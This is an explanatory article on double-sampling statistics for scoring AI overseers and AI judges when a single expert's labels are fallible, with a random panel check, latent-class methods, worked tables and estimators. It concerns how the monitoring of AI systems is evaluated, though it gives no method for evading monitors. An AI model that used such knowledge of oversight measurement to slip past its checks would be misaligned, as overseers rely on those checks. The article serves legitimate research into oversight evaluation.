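# Scoring AI oversight with single expert labels and a random panel check: double-sampling designs

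## What is being measured, and why a single expert's labels give the wrong score

Double sampling is a statistical method for estimating a rate when there are two ways to classify items, a cheap one that is sometimes wrong and an expensive one that is right. A researcher classifies every item the cheap way, classifies a random sample of them the expensive way as well, and uses that sample to correct the estimate for the whole set. The method dates from about 1970. AI safety researchers can use it to score an overseer, whose job is to catch an AI system's mistakes, when the experts who mark the overseer's work also make mistakes.

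*Scalable oversight* is the supervision of AI systems more capable than the people responsible for them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Their human experiments had 507 participants. Judges who read a debate picked the right answer 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% beforehand. Judges did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.25% before, 48.75% after).

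Figures like these need an answer key. Carro and colleagues had one because they wrote the questions themselves, as 100 pairs of one true and one false statement about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Much of the work that most needs oversight has no key. If an AI system drafts a research plan, someone has to judge whether the plan is sound, and competent people may disagree. Most oversight methods split a hard task into smaller ones and assume that a single human can judge each small task clearly and correctly. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), some of the small tasks are likely to remain hard judgement calls on which experts disagree. When experimenters use one expert's opinion as the key to score these methods, they also assume that a single human can judge correctly.

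An *item* is one AI answer, which is either flawed or sound. The overseer's verdict on it, O, is 1 for flawed and 0 for sound. The overseer can be a person, an AI system or both together. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for example, concerns human judges who can see the output of an AI system that they know is usually, but not always, right. One expert then labels every item with the same coding, and this *single expert label* is E. The *panel verdict*, T, comes from several experts who judge the item and settle their disagreements. T counts as the truth here, although panels can also err. Each panel verdict takes several experts' time, including the time they spend arguing, so a test with a thousand items can often include E for every item but T for only some.

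"Positive" always means flawed. (Papers on AI judges often code it the other way round, with 1 for a correct answer.) Three numbers describe the overseer:

- accuracy, P(O = T), the share of all items on which the overseer is right;
- sensitivity, P(O = 1 | T = 1), the share of truly flawed items that the overseer calls flawed;
- specificity, P(O = 0 | T = 0), the share of truly sound items that the overseer calls sound.

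Accuracy alone can make an overseer look better than it is. If 5% of the items are flawed, an overseer that passes everything is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

All three definitions use T, but a test with only one expert per item replaces T with E and so measures a different quantity. For a single item, let the *true score* Y be 1 if the overseer agrees with the panel, and let the *apparent score* S be 1 if the overseer agrees with the single expert. The overseer's accuracy is the average of Y, but the single-expert test gives the average of S.

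### How often experts are wrong

Experts err often enough for the distinction to matter. The best-documented evidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, with answers, from nearly 1,000 specialists. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by HLE's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describes two audits they ran before release. In each, students from leading US universities solved a sample of 200 questions in full, and organisers, question authors and auditors discussed any error the students flagged until they reached consensus. The paper puts the rate of expert disagreement after the second audit at 15.4%.

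A separate review flagged about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. The makers calculated that the same review would have flagged 25% if one dissenting expert were enough. So about seven of every twenty-five flags were dropped after other reviewers and the question's author gave their views. In several cases one reviewer knew of something decisive, such as a decades-old paper, that the others were unaware of. This is close to a direct comparison of lone experts with a panel, though it leaves out any flaw that every reviewer missed. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, had earlier found about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading in light of published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

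Lack of time explains part of this. The review rules in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the benchmark, did not require reviewers to verify a solution if doing so would take more than about five minutes.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, later reviewed all 2,500 items using outside experts, AI models as a cross-check, and their own specialists for final decisions. They passed 668 items as released, corrected and certified 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The 73% of items that did not pass as released are not all known scoring errors, because some corrections changed only the worked explanation, which plays no part in scoring, and nobody could settle the uncertain items either way. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% on the original questions to 43.3% on the corrected set, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording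 or answer had changed. Across the models tested, the average gain on the full set was 7 to 10 percentage points.

These are error rates for answer keys, and judging whether an AI's answer is sound or flawed is a somewhat different task. The way HLE's questions were selected also raises its error rate. It includes only questions that leading AI models failed, and a question with a wrong key easily passes that filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. On the other hand, HLE's answers are short and closed-ended, and expert labels on long, open-ended reasoning could well be less accurate. An expert error rate of 15% is therefore only a reasonable working assumption.

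### What expert error does to the score

Take an invented test with 1,000 items, each with an overseer verdict and a single expert label:

| | Expert: flawed (E = 1) | Expert: sound (E = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer: flawed (O = 1) | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Overseer: sound (O = 0) | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Scored against the expert's labels, the overseer has an accuracy of (180 + 600)/1,000 = 0.780, a sensitivity of 180/280 = 0.643 and a specificity of 600/720 = 0.833. The overseer passed 100 of the 280 items that the expert called flawed. Those 100 are a mixture of the overseer's misses and the expert's false alarms, and we can't separate them using the table, so the overseer may or may not miss more than a third of the flawed answers.

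With only two labels available, the overseer and the expert agree on an item if both are right or if both are wrong. Write A for the overseer's true accuracy, e for the share of items that the expert gets wrong, and q for the share that both get wrong. The expert alone is wrong on a share e − q, so both are right on A − (e − q). Adding the items on which both are wrong gives

apparent accuracy = A − e + 2q.

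The distortion is therefore 2q − e, which is negative if the overseer shares fewer than half of the expert's errors and positive if it shares more than half. Suppose the expert in the example is wrong on 15% of items. Then A = 0.780 + 0.15 − 2q, so the overseer's true accuracy is 0.93 if it shares none of the expert's errors and 0.63 if it shares all of them. The experimenter doesn't know the expert's error rate, but even if they did, the same 780 agreements would be compatible with both an excellent overseer and a poor one.

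Shared errors are plausible, because the overseer and the expert read the same answer and a fluent mistake can fool both. They are much less common in the HLE corrections, because two wrong answers to an open-ended short-answer question rarely match. A wrong key there nearly always lowers a model's score, and correcting it nearly always raises the score. But when the only choices are "flawed" and "sound", two wrong verdicts on an item must match, and the overseer gets credit for the mistake. It is therefore not safe to assume that single-expert scores are too low.

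Errors in the expert's labels can lower an overseer's apparent sensitivity far more than its apparent accuracy. Suppose an overseer never errs, 200 of 1,000 test items are flawed, and the expert labels 85% of the flawed items and 85% of the sound ones correctly. The expert calls 290 items flawed, 170 correctly and 120 wrongly. Against these labels, the perfect overseer has an accuracy of 0.85 and a specificity of 680/710 = 0.958, but a sensitivity of only 170/290 = 0.586. If only 100 items are flawed, its apparent sensitivity drops to 85/220 = 0.386. Because most items are sound, even a modest false-alarm rate means that many of the items the expert calls flawed are actually sound, and each one the overseer correctly passes counts as a miss. An overseer that copied the expert's labels would score 1 on all three measures, higher than the overseer that never errs.

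The same problem arises when experimenters use cheap labels from an AI judge to measure the quality of the AI's answers themselves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 50% of the answers are right, the judge accepts 60% on average; if 90% are right, it accepts 84%. The observed share is too high on average when the true share is below 75%, and too low when it is above. An experimenter who knows both error rates can work back from the observed share to the true one with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Without the error rates, the experimenter can't tell from the observed share whether to adjust it up or down.

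A bigger test does not correct the score. In the invented example, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.780 runs from 0.754 to 0.806 with 1,000 items, and would run from 0.777 to 0.783 with 100,000 items in the same proportions. Both are intervals for the rate of agreement with the expert. If the expert errs on 15% of items and the overseer shares a third of those errors, the overseer's true accuracy is 0.83, and the extra 99,000 items only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, credit Bross with showing in 1954 that ignoring misclassification can bias an estimate badly. He also showed that the observed counts contain no information about the misclassification rates, so that information has to come from another source.

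### Two measuring devices

In papers published from 1970 to 1972, Aaron Tenenbein suggested putting part of the sample through a classifier that makes no errors, as Evans, Guttman and colleagues recount. In the original problem, an expensive device that is always right and a cheap device that is sometimes wrong each sort units into two categories. The goal is to estimate p, the share of units that belong in one category. The investigator draws N units and classifies all of them with the cheap device, then draws n of those N and classifies them with the expensive device too. Tenenbein derived the maximum likelihood estimate of p (the value under which the observed counts are most probable) and its variance in large samples. He also found the N and n that reach a given precision at the lowest cost, or the best precision for a given budget, and compared the scheme with using the expensive device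 alone. In the 1972 paper, he extended the method to more than two categories.

The same setup works for any units, including the items of an oversight test. Here the category of interest is "the overseer is right", and Tenenbein's p is the overseer's accuracy. The cheap device compares O with E to give S, and the expensive device compares O with T to give Y. Sensitivity and specificity are a little harder to estimate, because only the panel can tell which items belong in their denominators.

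The overseer judges all N items, and one expert labels them all. The experimenter draws n of the items at random for the panel to judge, then combines the expert's and the panel's labels into one estimate. The draw must be random because, if the experimenter sent the panel the items that looked difficult, the expert's error rate on those items would be weak evidence about the rest. A random sample resembles the full set up to sampling error, which the experimenter can calculate. Scoring the overseer on the panel's n items alone would also be unbiased, but it would waste the information in the expert's other labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) makes the same point about AI-made labels in social research.

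In factory acceptance inspection, "double sampling" refers to an unrelated procedure in which inspectors draw a second sample only if the first is inconclusive.

The design's obvious weakness is that it depends on a classifier that is always right. Swartz and colleagues object that such a classifier may not exist or may cost too much. Checking only some of the items reduces the cost, but it doesn't make the classifier infallible. An expert panel is a better stand-in for the truth than a single expert, but it can still be wrong.

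No published oversight experiment appears to have used the full design, with one expert on every item, an adjudicating panel on a random part, and a corrected score for the overseer. The closest common practice is having humans check AI judges. Lee and colleagues let an AI judge mark a large test and estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a smaller set that humans also mark. They assume that the humans do not disagree, or that a protocol fixed in advance settles their disagreements, as the panel does here. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends a similar routine for AI scanners, which are programs that search the records of AI systems for particular behaviour. The routine is to run the scanner, draw a stratified sample of its results, obtain true labels for the sample and compare. If the scanner reports only detections, the sample should include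 items it did not flag, so that its misses can be found. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) also combines two kinds of label to estimate accuracy, but there the label that is easier to obtain is partial instead of fallible. A specialist who can't name the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, come closer than any of these. Their benchmark has 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contains a design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy in which an AI system has inserted a methodological flaw, and the model under test has to pick the sounder one. The pipeline that made the pairs also supplies the answer key, at little cost per item. Human validators with graduate training checked a stratified sample, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that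 86% of the items are valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%. They chose to spread the validators over many items instead of collecting several opinions on each, so there was no panel. They also didn't use the validity estimate to correct the models' scores. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder design in both orders of presentation on 77.9% of the items, but that figure measures agreement with the pipeline's labels, including those on the 14% or so of items that are probably invalid.

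## Why one or two labels per item cannot reveal accuracy, and how a random panel check can

In the invented test, the overseer and the expert agree on 780 of the 1,000 items and disagree on 220. If the overseer is right about every item, all 220 disagreements are the expert's mistakes, so the overseer is 100% accurate and the expert 78%. If the expert is right about every item, the expert is 100% accurate and the overseer 78%. The table has the same 180, 120, 100 and 600 items in its cells in both cases, so no calculation on it can tell them apart. Either rater's accuracy could also be below 78%, because both may be wrong about the same items. The table would be the same even if the overseer were wrong about every item and its accuracy were zero.

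Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. The overseer's accuracy is not identifiable from O and E, because every value from 0 to 100% fits the four proportions in the table.

### Counting the unknowns

The two raters' labels, O and E, sort the items into four cells. The four proportions must add up to 1, so only three are free. A full description also needs the truth, T. O, E and T together make eight cells with seven free proportions, which the two raters' three proportions can't determine.

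Most attempts to manage without the truth start by assuming *conditional independence*: once the truth about an item is known, one rater's error says nothing about another's. That leaves five unknowns, namely the share of items that are flawed and the sensitivity and specificity of each rater. Five is still two too many. Here are two sets of values that satisfy conditional independence and reproduce the running table exactly:

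| Share of items flawed | Overseer's sensitivity | Overseer's specificity | Overseer's accuracy | Expert's sensitivity | Expert's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.920 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.675 | 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.664 | 0.976 |

The overseer's accuracy hardly differs between the two rows, but it misses one flaw in ten in the first row and almost one in three in the second.

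More raters help only if the independence assumption holds. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of medical methods, compares the number of free proportions with the number of unknowns under conditional independence (second and third columns below). The last column shows the number of unknowns without that assumption.

| Raters | Free proportions in the data | Unknowns with conditional independence | Unknowns without it |
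|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |

If the raters' labels are conditionally independent given the truth, three raters provide as many independent observed frequencies as there are unknown parameters. Without that assumption, the unknowns outnumber the frequencies however many raters there are. Each new rater doubles the number of cells in the full table of labels and truth as well as in the observed table of labels alone, so the gap widens.

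### Two ways to manage without the truth

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, made the error rates estimable by adding a second population instead of a third rater. They considered two medical tests given to the same people in two populations. Each population gives a table with three free proportions, for a total of six. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, the unknowns are the tests' four rates and one disease rate per population, which also makes six. The disease rates have to differ, since otherwise the second table repeats the first. The two tests' errors also have to be conditionally independent. Even then, the equations have two solutions, which differ by swapping "diseased" and "healthy". Hui and Walter pick the one that fits prior knowledge, for instance that the established test does better than guessing.

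They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, with results for 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. The estimated disease rates were 2.7% and 71.7%. The method estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine missed 3.1%. The sanatorium researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, and there the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates agree well with these results, but the conditions were favourable. The two disease rates were so far apart that a cruder method, which treats the Mantoux test as perfect, gave nearly the same error rates for the Tine test. The 362 patients also provided a check only on missed cases, not on false alarms, because they all had the disease.

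An experimenter could copy this design with two batches of AI answers, one from a weaker model and one from a stronger model. The flaw rates would differ, but the weaker model's mistakes might also be easier to spot, so the overseer's sensitivity might not be the same in both batches. Some evidence suggests that raters' accuracy can vary this way. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled records of AI agents using the web. In that analysis, three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

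The other way out is a third rater, say a second expert who also labels every item. Ameur and colleagues give the equations. Write θ for the share of items that are flawed, and μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ for the share that each rater calls flawed. For each rater let J be sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Let c₁₂ be the covariance of raters 1 and 2, which is the share of items that both call flawed minus μ₁μ₂, and define c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. Finally, let m be the average over all items of the product of the three raters' deviations from their own means. If the raters are conditionally independent, then

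c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂, and likewise for the other two pairs;

m = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

The left-hand sides can be computed directly from the data. Dividing m² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves r = 1/[θ(1 − θ)] − 4, so θ(1 − θ) = 1/(r + 4). This equation has two solutions for θ, one on each side of one half. If all three raters do better than guessing, the sign of m determines which solution is correct. Rater 1's J then follows from J₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/[θ(1 − θ)c₂₃]. Their sensitivity is μ₁ + (1 − θ)J₁, and their false-alarm rate is μ₁ − θJ₁.

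Suppose a second expert joins the running example and calls 26% of the items flawed. The covariances are 0.096 for the overseer with either expert and 0.1024 for the two experts, and m is 0.04608. Then r is 2.25 and θ(1 − θ) is 0.16, so 20% of the items are flawed. The overseer's J is 0.75, its sensitivity is 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.90, and its false-alarm rate is 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Adding the second expert therefore appears to show that the first row of the table above is the correct one, even though nobody has established whether any particular item is flawed.

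In a real case described by Walter and Irwig, three experienced radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Under conditional independence, an estimated 5.4% of the men had it, and the readers missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. The estimates also gave the second reader over three times as many false alarms as either of the others. This could mean the second reader was the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the results are also consistent with the first and third readers making the same mistakes. When two readers make the same mistake, they outvote the third, and the method counts the third reader's correct reading as an error.

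### When raters share a blind spot

The radiologists read the X-rays separately, but conditional independence also requires that no flaw be harder to spot than another in a way that affects more than one rater. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, describe how medical tests violate this assumption. Several tests may all tend to miss mild cases of a disease, and another condition can cause false positives in two tests that work on a similar principle. In oversight, similarly, a subtle flaw is easy for everyone to miss, and an unusual but sound argument can look wrong to everyone. Walter and Irwig add that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients, and the same is presumably true of experts from one field.

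In the running example, the three-rater solution has 200 flawed items and 800 sound ones. Suppose that 100 of those 800 contain a flaw that neither the overseer nor either expert can detect. All three respond to these items as they do to sound ones, so the overseer flags 15 of the 100. The verdicts in the data are unchanged, but there are now 300 flawed items, of which the overseer has flagged 180 + 15 = 195. Its sensitivity is 0.65 and its accuracy 0.79, while the formula still gives 0.90 and 0.86. The formula estimates sensitivity only to the flaws that these raters can detect. Adding ten more experts with the same blind spot would give the same wrong estimates, and so would adding a second batch of items, as in Hui and Walter's method.

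No statistical test can find a blind spot of this kind, because the data are exactly what three independent raters would produce if the 100 items were sound. Partial blind spots do leave traces in the data, but these are hard to interpret. With three raters, the seven unknowns use up all seven free proportions, leaving none for a test, whereas four raters leave six to spare. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four diagnostic tests under 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 data sets for each. Two of the tests had correlated results among diseased patients, and the other two were independent. Okkaoglu and colleagues fitted a model that wrongly assumed all four were independent, then applied the usual checks. The checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of cases, but they pointed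 to the correct pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and to the two independent tests 50% to 65% of the time. A plausible reason is that the model treats the strong agreement within the correlated pair as a sign of accuracy and shifts its estimate of who is diseased towards that pair's results, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained. The model overestimated the sensitivity of the correlated tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points in the worst few per cent of cases.

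An analyst can instead put the dependence into the model. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend doing so even when it is unclear whether any dependence exists, because the more general model lost little precision in their simulations. Those simulations favored the method, though, because the dependence had the same mathematical form in the simulated data as in the fitted models, and the models correctly treated a fifth test as independent of the other four. In practice the analyst has to guess the form. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that a wrong guess could bias estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and that in most practical situations the data gave little help in choosing between the rival forms.

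A more modest approach is to put a limit on the dependence and report a range. In a simulated example by Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate is 0.525 and assuming independence gives 0.502. When the limit matches the dependence in the simulation, the range is 0.413 to 0.597, which contains the true rate but is 18 percentage points wide. The limit can't come from the judges' verdicts. Ameur and colleagues say it has to come from an outside source, such as human labels, or from a range of values fixed in advance. An experimenter who has to pay for human labels anyway may as well use them to estimate accuracy directly.

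### What the panel adds

The joint distribution of O, E and T has seven free proportions. The labels on all N items give three of them, because they show how many items fall in each of the four combinations of O and E. The other four are the shares of truly flawed items within each combination, which a panel can estimate by judging a random sample of items. The overseer's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity can all be calculated from these seven proportions. So can the share of items on which the overseer and the expert are both wrong, which a method based on conditional independence has to assume instead of measuring.

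Because the draw is random, the panel's findings carry over to the unchecked items. In the terms that Alonzo uses in a review of diagnostic studies with incomplete verification, the absent panel verdicts are "missing completely at random": whether one is missing depends neither on the data the experimenter has nor on the data the experimenter lacks. (Unequal chances of selection are also workable if the experimenter sets them and corrects for them.)

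Suppose the panel judges a random 200 of the 1,000 items in the running example. The table below shows how many flawed items the panel should find on average, first if the raters' errors are independent and 200 items are flawed, and then if there are 100 further flaws that only the panel can detect.

| Overseer's and expert's verdicts | All items | Items the panel checks | Flawed, if errors are independent | Flawed, with 100 hidden flaws |
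|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "flawed" | 180 | 36 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Overseer "flawed", expert "sound" | 120 | 24 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Overseer "sound", expert "flawed" | 100 | 20 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Both "sound" | 600 | 120 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 40.0 | 60.0 |

The overseer's and the expert's labels are the same in both situations, and any further rater with the same blind spot would also give the same labels in both. The panel's verdicts differ greatly, most of all in the fourth row, where the panel should find about 15 flawed items in one situation and almost none in the other. Sending the panel only the items on which the overseer and the expert disagree is a natural way to save its time, but an experimenter who did this would never check that row.

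Medical statisticians have studied a related compromise, in which every patient gets several fallible tests and some also get a definitive one. In *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008), Albert and Dodd followed up their 2004 warning by extending two kinds of model so that patients with and without a definitive result both contribute to the estimates. They considered definitive testing of a purely random group as well as testing that depended on the patient's other results, and they applied the models to a study of digital X-rays for gastric cancer. They found it easier to choose between rival models once some patients had a definitive result. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary of both papers, even a small percentage of definitive results made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

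Albert and Dodd's simulations used six tests with the same accuracy. Koukounari and colleagues repeated the simulations with tests of differing accuracy, in a study of diagnosis for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. They concluded that when the disease is rare, definitive results for part of the sample are needed to reduce bias in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Flaws are likely to be rare in oversight too, since a good AI system may produce few of them. *Assessing Binary Measurement Systems* (2016) examined pass–fail inspection in manufacturing, where each part went through the fallible inspection several times. Verifying as few as 10% of the parts gave estimates about as precise and robust as verifying all of them.

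That 10% is not a rule for oversight tests. The medical and factory studies had several fallible measurements of each unit and used a statistical model to extract information from the unverified units. A test with one expert label per item can extract less information from its unverified items, but it needs no such model because the seven proportions come directly from counting.

Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation. One method used the verdicts of three AI judges and the independence equations given above, with no human labels. The other combined cheap verdicts on every item with human labels on a random 10%. The two methods were about equally accurate when the judges' errors had little dependence. As the experimenters raised the dependence to 0.231, the average error of the method without human labels roughly quadrupled, from 0.0085 to 0.0343, and a user could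 not have detected the increase from the three judges' verdicts. The average error of the method with the 10% audit stayed between 0.0062 and 0.0096 throughout.

Real AI judges may be more dependent than that. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of public data that found dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 between judges on records with the same true outcome and similar length. Some of it came from a pair of judges built on the same underlying model. If those figures are on the same scale as the 0.231, the simulation tested only much weaker dependence than real judges show. Ameur and colleagues recommend the random audit as the default whenever there is money for human labels, with the panel of AI judges as a supplementary check. They also treat the human labels as correct, as the calculations here treat the panel's labels.

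The panel check makes accuracy identifiable, and the single expert labels make the estimate more precise. But identifiability only guarantees the right answer with unlimited checking, and a small sample can easily miss what a large one would find. In the example with hidden flaws, about 76 of the 1,000 items have a flaw that both the overseer and the expert missed. A random check of 20 items would include none of those 76 about one time in five.

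## Combining the panel's verdicts with the single expert's labels

In the running example, the panel judges a random 200 of the 1,000 items. A real draw will not match the expected counts exactly. Suppose this one comes out as follows:

| Overseer's and expert's verdicts | All items | Items the panel checks | Flawed, according to the panel | Overseer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "flawed" | 180 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
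| Overseer "flawed", expert "sound" | 120 | 28 | 12 | 12 |
| Overseer "sound", expert "flawed" | 100 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Both "sound" | 600 | 115 | 7 | 108 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 66 | 161 |

The overseer's estimated accuracy is 0.780 from the expert's labels alone and 161/200 = 0.805 from the checked items alone. Replacing the expert's labels with the panel's verdicts on the checked items removes only a fifth of the bias on average, because the 800 unchecked items keep all of the expert's errors. The overseer agrees with the expert on 630 of those 800 items, so this method gives (630 + 161)/1,000 = 0.791. Tenenbein's estimator also corrects the score on the unchecked items.

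### The maximum likelihood estimate

The cheap classification here is the apparent score S (agreement with the expert), and the true one is Y (agreement with the panel). Three unknown proportions describe how S and Y are distributed:

- π, the share of items on which the overseer agrees with the expert;
- μ₁, the share of those items on which the overseer is right;
- μ₀, the share of the remaining items on which the overseer is right.

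The overseer's accuracy is πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknowns. An unchecked item shows only S, so it contributes a factor of π if S = 1 and 1 − π if S = 0. A checked item contributes the same factor multiplied by the probability of Y given S. For example, a checked item on which the overseer agrees with the expert and is right contributes πμ₁. Because the draw is random, whether an item was drawn carries no information about Y and adds no factor that depends on the unknowns.

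Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of items with S = 1 and S = 0. Let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of those that the panel checks, and y₁ and y₀ the numbers of checked items on which the overseer is right. Multiplying the factors for all the items and taking the logarithm gives

log L = N₁ log π + N₀ log(1 − π)
  + y₁ log μ₁ + (n₁ − y₁) log(1 − μ₁)
  + y₀ log μ₀ + (n₀ − y₀) log(1 − μ₀).

Each line contains only one unknown, so the three can be maximised separately. The derivative of the first line is N₁/π − N₀/(1 − π), which is zero when π = N₁/N. In the same way, the second line is largest at μ₁ = y₁/n₁ and the third at μ₀ = y₀/n₀. The first estimate uses all N items, and the other two use only the checked items. Since the maximum likelihood estimate of a function of the unknowns is that function of their estimates,

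estimated accuracy = (N₁/N)(y₁/n₁) + (N₀/N)(y₀/n₀).

This is the post-stratified estimator. "Strata" are groups, and "post" means that the experimenter sorts the items into them after drawing the sample.

In the example, the overseer and the expert agree on 780 items. The panel checks 150 of these and finds the overseer right on 33 + 108 = 141. They disagree on 220 items, of which the panel checks 50 and finds the overseer right on 12 + 8 = 20. The estimate is

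0.78 × 141/150 + 0.22 × 20/50 = 0.733 + 0.088 = 0.821.

The combined estimate is higher than the 0.805 from the checked items alone because the random draw happened to include too many disagreements. Disagreements make up 25% of the checked items but only 22% of the full set, and the overseer is right on 40% of them, compared with 94% of the agreements. The estimator corrects for this by counting each checked agreement as 780/150 = 5.2 items and each checked disagreement as 220/50 = 4.4, whereas the simple average counts every checked item as 5.

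*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), applies the same design to AI judges, with the judge's verdict as the error-prone label and a human's as the true one. They write the likelihood in terms of the true rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The probability of an unchecked item's verdict then involves all three unknowns, so they maximise the likelihood numerically. The two sets of unknowns describe the same distributions, so the estimate is the same. They also derive an estimator from the general theory of efficient estimation. It fills in each item's true label with the average for its group, then adds the average error of those values on the checked items. With yes-or-no labels, those errors cancel within each group, which leaves the post-stratified estimator. They show that, in large samples, no other well-behaved estimator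 using the same data has a smaller variance.

Chen and colleagues also tried the efficient estimator on real data, using 1,401 comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two chatbots' answers. The data covered three pairs of chatbots, and two AI judges labelled every comparison. For each pair, Chen and colleagues kept a random 10% of the human choices, estimated how often people preferred the first chatbot, and compared the estimate with the true rate in the full set. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The efficient estimator's 90% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time. In three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, the intervals based on the AI judge's labels alone never contained it.

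### Conditions on the checked items

The estimator depends on how often the overseer is right given the single expert's label, which limits where the checked items can come from. In *Estimating from Cross-sectional Categorical Data Subject to Misclassification and Double Sampling*, Tzavidis and Lin distinguish two ways of describing a fallible classifier. *Misclassification probabilities*, such as sensitivity and specificity, are the chances of each label given the true category. *Calibration probabilities*, such as μ₁ and μ₀, are the chances of each true category given the label. They credit Tenenbein with proving in 1972 that the estimator built on calibration probabilities is the maximum likelihood estimator.

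Calibration probabilities change with the mix of items, even if the classifier stays the same. The expert described earlier correctly labels 85% of flawed items and 85% of sound ones. When the flaw rate falls from 20% to 10%, the share of items flagged by this expert that really are flawed falls from 59% to 39%. The panel must therefore check items from the test itself or, as Tzavidis and Lin allow, an independent random sample from the same population. Panel verdicts from a test of a different AI system would not be suitable.

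The order of labeling also matters. Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, warns that the cheap classifications must come before the true ones, because changing the cheap labels to match the true ones exaggerates their accuracy. In the running example, suppose the expert sees the panel's 200 verdicts and revises the labels on those items to match. Then S equals Y on every checked item, so μ₁ is estimated as 1 and μ₀ as 0. The correction disappears and the estimate falls to 0.791, the same as if the experimenter had overwritten the labels. The revised labels are more accurate, but they can no longer be used to estimate how often the expert is wrong on the 800 items the panel did not see.

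### Sensitivity, specificity and the expert's own score

To estimate accuracy, the experimenter only needs to sort items by whether the overseer and the expert agree. Sensitivity also requires an estimate of how many items are flawed and how many of those the overseer flagged, so the experimenter has to keep all four combinations of O and E separate. The derivation is the same as before, except that the fallible label has four values instead of two. Erdem gives the general formula for two fallible classifiers and a true one. The formula multiplies each group's share of all items by the true rate among its checked items, then adds the results. In one of his examples, a crop survey, the fallible classifiers are satellite data and aerial photographs, and the true one is a check on the ground. Erdem assumed that the two fallible classifiers err independently, but the formula doesn't use that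 assumption because each group has its own rate.

For the 1,000 items, the estimated numbers of flawed items are:

| Overseer's and expert's verdicts | Calculation | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "flawed" | 180 × 33/35 | 169.7 | 10.3 |
| Overseer "flawed", expert "sound" | 120 × 12/28 | 51.4 | 68.6 |
| Overseer "sound", expert "flawed" | 100 × 14/22 | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| Both "sound" | 600 × 7/115 | 36.5 | 563.5 |
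| Total | | 321.3 | 678.7 |

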